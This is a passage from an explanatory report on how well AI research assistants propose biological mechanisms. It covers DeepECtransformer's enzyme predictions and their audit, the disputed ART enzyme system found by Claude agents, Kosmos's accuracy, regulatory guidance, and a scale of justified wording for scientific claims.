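Anthropic reports success on 14 of 15 targets. In a footnote, it discloses that it left out a sixteenth because the protein clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately. Leaving out an inconclusive experiment is defensible, but the most cautious figure is 14 of 16.

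High-affinity binding is also only the first step toward a drug, as Anthropic notes. A protein can attach to TNFα, a signal that causes inflammation, without stopping the signal. It can also bind somewhere other than the site Claude designed it for, in which case the design succeeded for the wrong reason. Changing a few amino acids at the intended site would test this, because a protein that attaches there should then bind more weakly or not at all. Anthropic plans further measurements to confirm the hit rates.

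### Why these results don't give a general success rate

Pooling the drug tests doesn't give a useful success rate, because the result depends heavily on which studies are included and doesn't describe any population of proposals of interest. The two Co-Scientist studies together had 5 successes out of 8, or 63%. Adding Robin's 15 drugs, with only Y-27632 and ripasudil counted as successes, lowers the rate to 7 out of 23, or 30%.

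Both figures also measure outcomes. All ten of the cancer drugs that Lin and colleagues examined killed cancer cells, but none needed its supposed target to do so. A 63% success rate in outcome tests could therefore occur with almost any rate of correct mechanisms, including a very low one.

We don't know how many laboratories tried an assistant's suggestions, found nothing and moved on. Suppose 100 laboratories each test three proposals, each with a 10% chance of passing. About three of the laboratories will see at least two successes by luck, and those three have the most reason to publish. The larger published studies are less likely to be flukes of this kind, but the liver test of Co-Scientist's proposals involved just three. Clinical Laboratory International reports that the Co-Scientist and Robin papers both call for better access to negative and unpublished results.

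Any success rate would also soon be out of date. Nature Asia's release says that Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0 and that Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Newer models have replaced all three. The newer models may propose better mechanisms, but so far the evidence for that comes mostly from other kinds of tests.

Larger samples are easiest to get when one experiment can test many proposals. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) uses aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and attach to a target. The aim was an experiment quick enough to repeat over several rounds that would measure both strands that bind and strands that don't. With results for both, an assistant can learn from its failed proposals and an evaluator can count them.

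For drug mechanisms, the nearest equivalent is probably a CRISPR screen in which each cell loses a different gene and all the cells receive the drug. One screen can check the proposed targets from many competing explanations at once, and it also records which genes make no difference when lost. It would work poorly for targets that cells need to survive, such as CDK11.

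## How do claims come to exceed the evidence, and what wording is justified?

*Overclaiming* means stating more than the tests can support. It often starts from a correct result. For example, a laboratory might show that a protein can perform a reaction in a test tube, then describe that reaction in its paper as the protein's function. If a curator copies the function into a database without noting that the reaction was only shown in a test tube, an evaluator may later use the entry as a gold answer.

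### Three tests for 464 predictions

*Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepECtransformer, the enzyme program that de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues reviewed. The program was trained to predict *EC numbers*, four-part codes for the reactions that enzymes speed up. The first part gives the general type of reaction, and the last part is the most specific and often identifies the substance the enzyme acts on. DeepECtransformer predicted EC numbers for 464 of 1,569 *E. coli* proteins whose functions had little experimental support.

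The researchers tested three of these predictions. They began with 295 proteins for which only DeepECtransformer gave a complete EC number, and kept the 179 that another program predicted to be soluble. They then drew three at random, one from each of three enzyme classes, which was fairer than testing the most promising predictions. All three proteins performed their predicted reactions faster than the known enzymes used for comparison. But the Wilson interval for 3 out of 3 runs from 44% to 100%, so more than half of the 179 predictions could have been wrong.

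DeepECtransformer had also scored well on known enzymes, with 97% precision on about two million sequences that Kim and colleagues had kept out of the training data. However, they had split the sequences at random, so many of the test enzymes probably had close relatives in the training data. Older software had also assigned most of the database's labels, so the score partly measured agreement with that software.

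### What the audit found

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared 453 of the predictions with databases and published papers, one protein at a time:

| Result of the audit | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in the UniProt database | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than the existing description | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
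| The same EC number repeated for many proteins, mostly in error | 126 |

By this count, 166 predictions (37%) were correct and 245 (54%) conflicted with the evidence. If all 42 uncertain predictions turned out to be correct, the total would rise to 46%.

Most of the correct predictions were already known. Of the 136 already in UniProt, 121 had the same EC number there, and 87% of those numbers were in the version used to build the training data, so the program could have been reproducing them from that data. Published papers already supported the three correct predictions that were not in UniProt.

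Some of the contradicted predictions conflicted with basic facts about *E. coli*. The program labeled the protein YjhQ as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, but *E. coli* doesn't make mycothiol and lacks the other genes needed to do so. The program also gave another protein, YrhB, a function that the enzyme QueD already performs. When researchers disabled the gene for QueD, the bacteria lost that activity, which would be surprising if YrhB could supply it too.

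The repeated EC numbers look like popularity bias. DeepECtransformer labeled 12 of the proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of bacterial sensor. None of the 12 resembles a known histidine kinase, and experiments had already shown that eight have other functions. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suspect that when the program can't distinguish between functions, it predicts the ones that are common in its training data.

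The audit is limited because the reviewers ran no new experiments, and a protein with one known function may have a second. Repeated predictions aren't necessarily wrong either, since *E. coli* has 29 annotated histidine kinases. But even without the repeated predictions, the audit found 119 predictions that were contradicted, compared with only three that were correct and missing from UniProt.

### How YciO passed its test

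The audit also reached a different conclusion about the three proteins that had passed in the laboratory:

| Protein | Test-tube activity, compared with the known enzyme Kim and colleagues chose | Audit's view of the predicted function |
|---|---|---|
| YgfF | 1.5 times as high | Correct |
| YjdM | 2.3 times as high | Uncertain |
| YciO | At least 6 times as high | Wrong |

YciO was predicted to perform the first step in making a chemical modification of transfer RNA, the molecule that brings amino acids to the cell's protein-making machinery. In *E. coli*, a related protein, TsaC, performs this step. YciO has most of the same amino acids at its active site, so a program could easily confuse the two.

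YciO did perform the reaction in the test tube, but its activity was very weak and looked strong only because of the choice of comparison. Kim and colleagues compared it with published values for an enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, and YciO's activity was higher. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared it with TsaC from *E. coli* itself, at the same enzyme concentration and under similar conditions. TsaC made 2.8 micromoles of product per liter per minute, and YciO made 0.14 nanomoles, which is 20,000 times less.

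Experiments in living cells had already shown that YciO does not do TsaC's job. Its weak activity in the test tube may be left over from a common ancestor, or YciO may need a partner protein that was missing there. YciO also has a large, positively charged surface that TsaC lacks, and in many species its gene is next to one involved in processing ribosomal RNA. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think this suggests a role in RNA metabolism, but they leave the function open.

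YjdM is a harder case because it was highly active in its predicted reaction, which breaks down phosphonoacetate, a compound containing phosphorus. Earlier work suggested that *E. coli* doesn't have this activity, and in most other species the gene isn't near genes for using such compounds. The protein can evidently perform the reaction, but nobody has shown that the cell uses the protein this way.

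Kim and colleagues accurately wrote in the abstract that they had validated the *enzymatic activities* of three proteins. In the introduction, they wrote that the same experiments showed the program could "discover metabolic functions of proteins that were previously unknown", a claim that needs evidence from living cells. Elsewhere they were more careful. They described predictions that disagree with existing database entries as candidates for further review and noted that experiments are necessary.

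They also supported the YciO prediction by examining which parts of the sequence received the most attention from the program. Those parts matched a pattern typical of TsaC's family, which they took as a sign that the program understood the protein's functional regions. But YciO belongs to a related family and shares much of that pattern, so a program that failed to distinguish the two families would probably highlight the same parts.

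### An enzyme system whose function nobody knows

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its new molecular biology laboratory. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, which comes from phages, includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

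*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a team asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new reverse transcriptase systems. The agents worked for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions without human input. They collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to review. *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (The Express Tribune, 2026), a news agency account, puts the final number of candidates at 20.

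An agent found ART during a side investigation. It was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noted a repeating pattern visible "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, the agent counted the repeats, looked for similar known systems and checked what other researchers had published. Each ART system has the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 copies of a short DNA repeat. The row resembles a CRISPR array, where bacteria keep the templates for RNA guides that direct enzymes to matching DNA or RNA. But ART lacks the *cas* genes that CRISPR systems have near the array.

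Anthropic's scientists then tested ART in the laboratory and found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, these made up to 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. This is good evidence that the array is active. The team had not shown that the enzyme works or that it acts on these RNAs, and Anthropic said it did not know what the system does.

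The resemblance to CRISPR is therefore weak evidence of ART's function. Anthropic points out that only a handful of known systems share ART's features and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. This is a reason to study ART, but YciO's resemblance to a protein of known function was not enough to establish what YciO does.

### Who found it, and what did they find?

The announcement led to three disputes, over novelty, credit and mechanism. News coverage often ran them together, but different evidence would settle each.

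The dispute over novelty began when Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the pattern. Martínez Ron (2026), in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus ideas*, reports that Mestre claims to have described the system in 2022. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), that description was in his unpublished doctoral work. Mestre could therefore have been first even if no published paper described ART. The agent's literature search couldn't have found unpublished work, so it supports only the statement that the agent found no published description. Comparing a dated copy of the earlier work with Anthropic's preprint could show whether the two describe the same system.

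Credit depends partly on whether Claude reached the result independently. Mestre's team had regularly used Claude in its research, and he suspects that its conversations with Claude contributed to the finding. Anthropic denies this, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Mestre said he would stop using Claude despite the denial.

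The similarity of the two findings doesn't show that one came from the other, since two groups searching the same kind of public DNA data can notice the same repeats. The agent's record of reading the DNA doesn't rule out a contribution from memory, because Zhang and Li proved that a single run can't establish that an answer depended on the evidence. Anthropic could let outsiders check whether the conversations were in the training data, and could repeat the search with a model trained before they took place. If that model also found ART, the conversations would not have been necessary, but if it failed, the reason could simply be that the older model was less capable.

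Credit also depends on who did which part of the work. The agents ran the 21.5-hour search on their own, but scientists set its goal, reviewed the reports and did the laboratory tests. It is therefore misleading to say the whole project was done "autonomously", although the word is fair for the search.

Nobody claims to know the mechanism. The biologist Lucas Harrington objected to the word "discovery" in a post that Eli Lilly's chief executive endorsed. Harrington argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. He suggested setting a high bar now so that people will appreciate it when an AI does find a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

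Others were more favorable. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, called the work a major advance because the AI did most of it on its own, but noted that ART may turn out to have no practical use. MIT Technology Review rejected the word "discovery" but judged that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring was legitimate scientific work, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot.

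Both views are reasonable. Biologists count new genes and structures as discoveries before anyone knows what they are for, and CRISPR was first known only as an unexplained repeat. But a new structure is not a new mechanism. The announcement features one of the 19 reports, so it doesn't show how often the search succeeds.

### Why interpretations are less reliable than analyses

An evaluation of the AI research assistant Kosmos suggests that its claims are most likely to be wrong when they go beyond the data. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) introduced the system in *Kosmos*. Their company, Edison Scientific, grew out of FutureHouse, which built Robin. Kosmos works for hours on a data set and a research goal, alternating between data analysis and literature searches, and then writes a report. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of these reports:

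| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine findings | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The percentages are consistent with 47 accurate statements out of 55 for data analysis, 23 out of 28 for literature and 11 out of 19 for interpretation. The interval for interpretation is wide, from 36% to 77%, and statements from the same report may share errors. Still, chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as that between data analysis (85.5%) and interpretation (57.9%).

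Proposed mechanisms are mostly interpretation, so the overall figure of 79.4% is too optimistic for them. It is high mainly because most of the statements checked were about data or literature. A reader who confirms several of a report's calculations may also come to trust its explanation, which rerunning the code doesn't test. Eulig's agents, for example, got correct results from the simulated detector but explained them wrongly.

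Newer models may interpret data better than those Kosmos used in 2025. Evaluators can check this by continuing to score each type of statement separately.

### Experiments and trials aimed at the wrong target

An overclaim can waste more of a laboratory's time than checking it would take. Suppose a paper says that drug D reduces scarring by blocking enzyme E, when the laboratory has shown only that D lowers collagen. Chemists who believe the paper will try to make versions of D that block E more strongly and other proteins less. If D works through another protein, these versions may not work. The chemists could spend years finding out why, when deleting E first would have given them a strong hint.

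Zitnik proposes that AI systems keep a record that connects each experimental result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists choose which experiments to do. Such a record could limit this problem if it also included the exact link each experiment tested. The chemists would then see that nobody had tested E.

Mistakes about a drug's target matter more once patients are taking part in trials. The drug supposed to block MELK was already in trials when Sheltzer's laboratory found that cancer cells can grow without that protein. A mistaken target can lead doctors to recruit the wrong patients, measure the wrong protein in their blood or choose the wrong dose. The trial might then fail even though the drug could have helped other patients.

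### How a prediction becomes a gold answer

Unverified output can also enter databases and later become the standard for judging new programs. After their work on *E. coli*, Kim and colleagues applied DeepECtransformer to about 128 million protein sequences from 70,600 genomes and offered the results as a resource for finding unknown functions. The results include links between 7.7 million sequences and 271 reactions for which a major enzyme database listed no protein. Such a list of candidates is useful as long as everyone who copies from it keeps the label "predicted".

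Databases had this problem before language models. Annotation software often treats related proteins as if they all had the same function. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite research in which such errors affected up to 80% of the members of some protein families and grew more common over time. They also note that programs based on protein language models are becoming mainstream tools for assigning known functions to similar proteins.

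This can distort a score, as a small change to the running example shows. The assistant matches 30 of 40 gold answers. Suppose a curator adds 40 of its untested proposals to the database, and 21% of them are true, the same share as among all 960 uncovered proposals. If the assistant repeats its answers, it will match 70 of 80, and its score will rise from 75% to 88%. But only about 38 of the 80 answers are true, so its real precision on this set is 48%. An assistant that gave the same answers but corrected some of the false ones would get a lower score.

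The same programs can also help correct errors in databases. UniProt listed one enzyme from the alga *Botryococcus braunii* as a lactate dehydrogenase, but DeepECtransformer predicted that it was a malate dehydrogenase. Kim and colleagues rightly tested the enzyme before treating the prediction as a correction, and the experiment confirmed the prediction.

The practical remedy is to store the type of evidence with every entry and keep it when the entry is copied. The Gene Ontology already uses codes to distinguish annotations based on direct laboratory tests from those that software assigned without human review. An evaluator can then build the gold set from experimental entries alone. For mechanisms, each link in the chain needs its own evidence label, because a laboratory may have tested one link while an assistant guessed the rest.

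### What drug regulators ask for

Drug regulators check some AI evidence, but mostly after the drug discovery stage. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI that companies use to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft excludes drug discovery. It says a company should state the question, explain the AI model's role in answering it, and assess the risk, which depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company should then test the model to a standard that fits the risk and document the results.

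The European Medicines Agency (EMA) took a slightly different position in a 2024 reflection paper, which generally considers AI in drug discovery low risk from a regulatory perspective because poor performance mainly hurts the developer. But if the results become part of the evidence for a regulatory decision, the developer should follow the principles for nonclinical development. In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA also published ten joint principles for good AI practice in drug development, including a clearly defined use for each model, documented data and testing in proportion to risk. These principles are broad and don't set a test that a proposed mechanism must pass.

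So neither agency checks an announcement that an AI has discovered how a disease works. A company seeking drug approval must show that its drug is safe and effective, but it doesn't have to show how the drug works. However, US rules require the mechanism section of a prescription drug's label to summarize what is known about the drug's action in humans and to say if the mechanism is unknown. Papers and press releases about AI proposals could follow the same rule.

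### A scale from "proposed" to "established"

The right wording depends on what the experiments could have shown to be wrong. The scale below has five levels:

| Justified wording | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "We propose that X acts through Z" | A chain specific enough for an experiment to contradict | The explanation of the failed colitis trial through gp130 |
| "Existing data support this" | Data that played no part in forming the proposal and could have counted against it | POPPER's analysis of ZAP70 and interleukin-2 |
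| "X has this effect under these conditions" | A controlled experiment that measures the effect | Ripasudil's effect on engulfing in retinal cells |
| "X acts through Z in these cells" | An intervention on Z that changes the effect as predicted, with checks that the tool did no other damage | OTS964 and CDK11 |
| "The mechanism is established" | Tests of every important link by independent groups and different methods, in the setting the claim is about, with the main rival explanations excluded | Imatinib and BCR-ABL1 in chronic myeloid leukemia |

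The levels do not always come in this order. A drug's effect can be well documented while its mechanism is only a guess, so evidence at the third level is not evidence about Z. Even at the top level, questions can remain, such as whether BCR-ABL1 alone is enough to cause leukemia.

Most of DeepECtransformer's new predictions belong at the first level. YciO, YjdM and YgfF all reached the third level for their activity in a test tube. YgfF's predicted function also fits an independent classification of its protein family, but YciO's should be described as "contradicted". A contradicted proposal should stay on record with the evidence against it, so that later programs and curators don't repeat it.

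ART's short RNAs are also at the third level. The system's function has no level yet, because nobody has proposed a specific function to test. A fair description would be "Claude agents found a repeat array next to a reverse transcriptase, and laboratory tests show that it produces short RNAs". Novelty and credit need separate sentences, such as "We found no published description" and "The agents ran the search, and our scientists did the experiments". After Mestre's claim, the sentence about novelty should also mention his unpublished work.

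Kosmos's interpretations start at the first level, no matter how accurate the analyses behind them are. Robin's proposal spans two levels because ripasudil's effect on engulfing has been measured, while its benefit to patients is still a proposal. Co-Scientist's explanation of how cf-PICIs spread reached the fourth level because of experiments Penadés, Costa and their colleagues had done.

The word "validated" is ambiguous because it can refer to a claim at any level. Writers can avoid this by naming what the experiment tested. For drug D, if the drug-resistant form of enzyme E had prevented the fall in collagen, a justified summary would be: "Drug D lowers collagen in cultured scar-forming cells by blocking enzyme E. We propose, but have not tested, that it would reduce liver scarring in patients."
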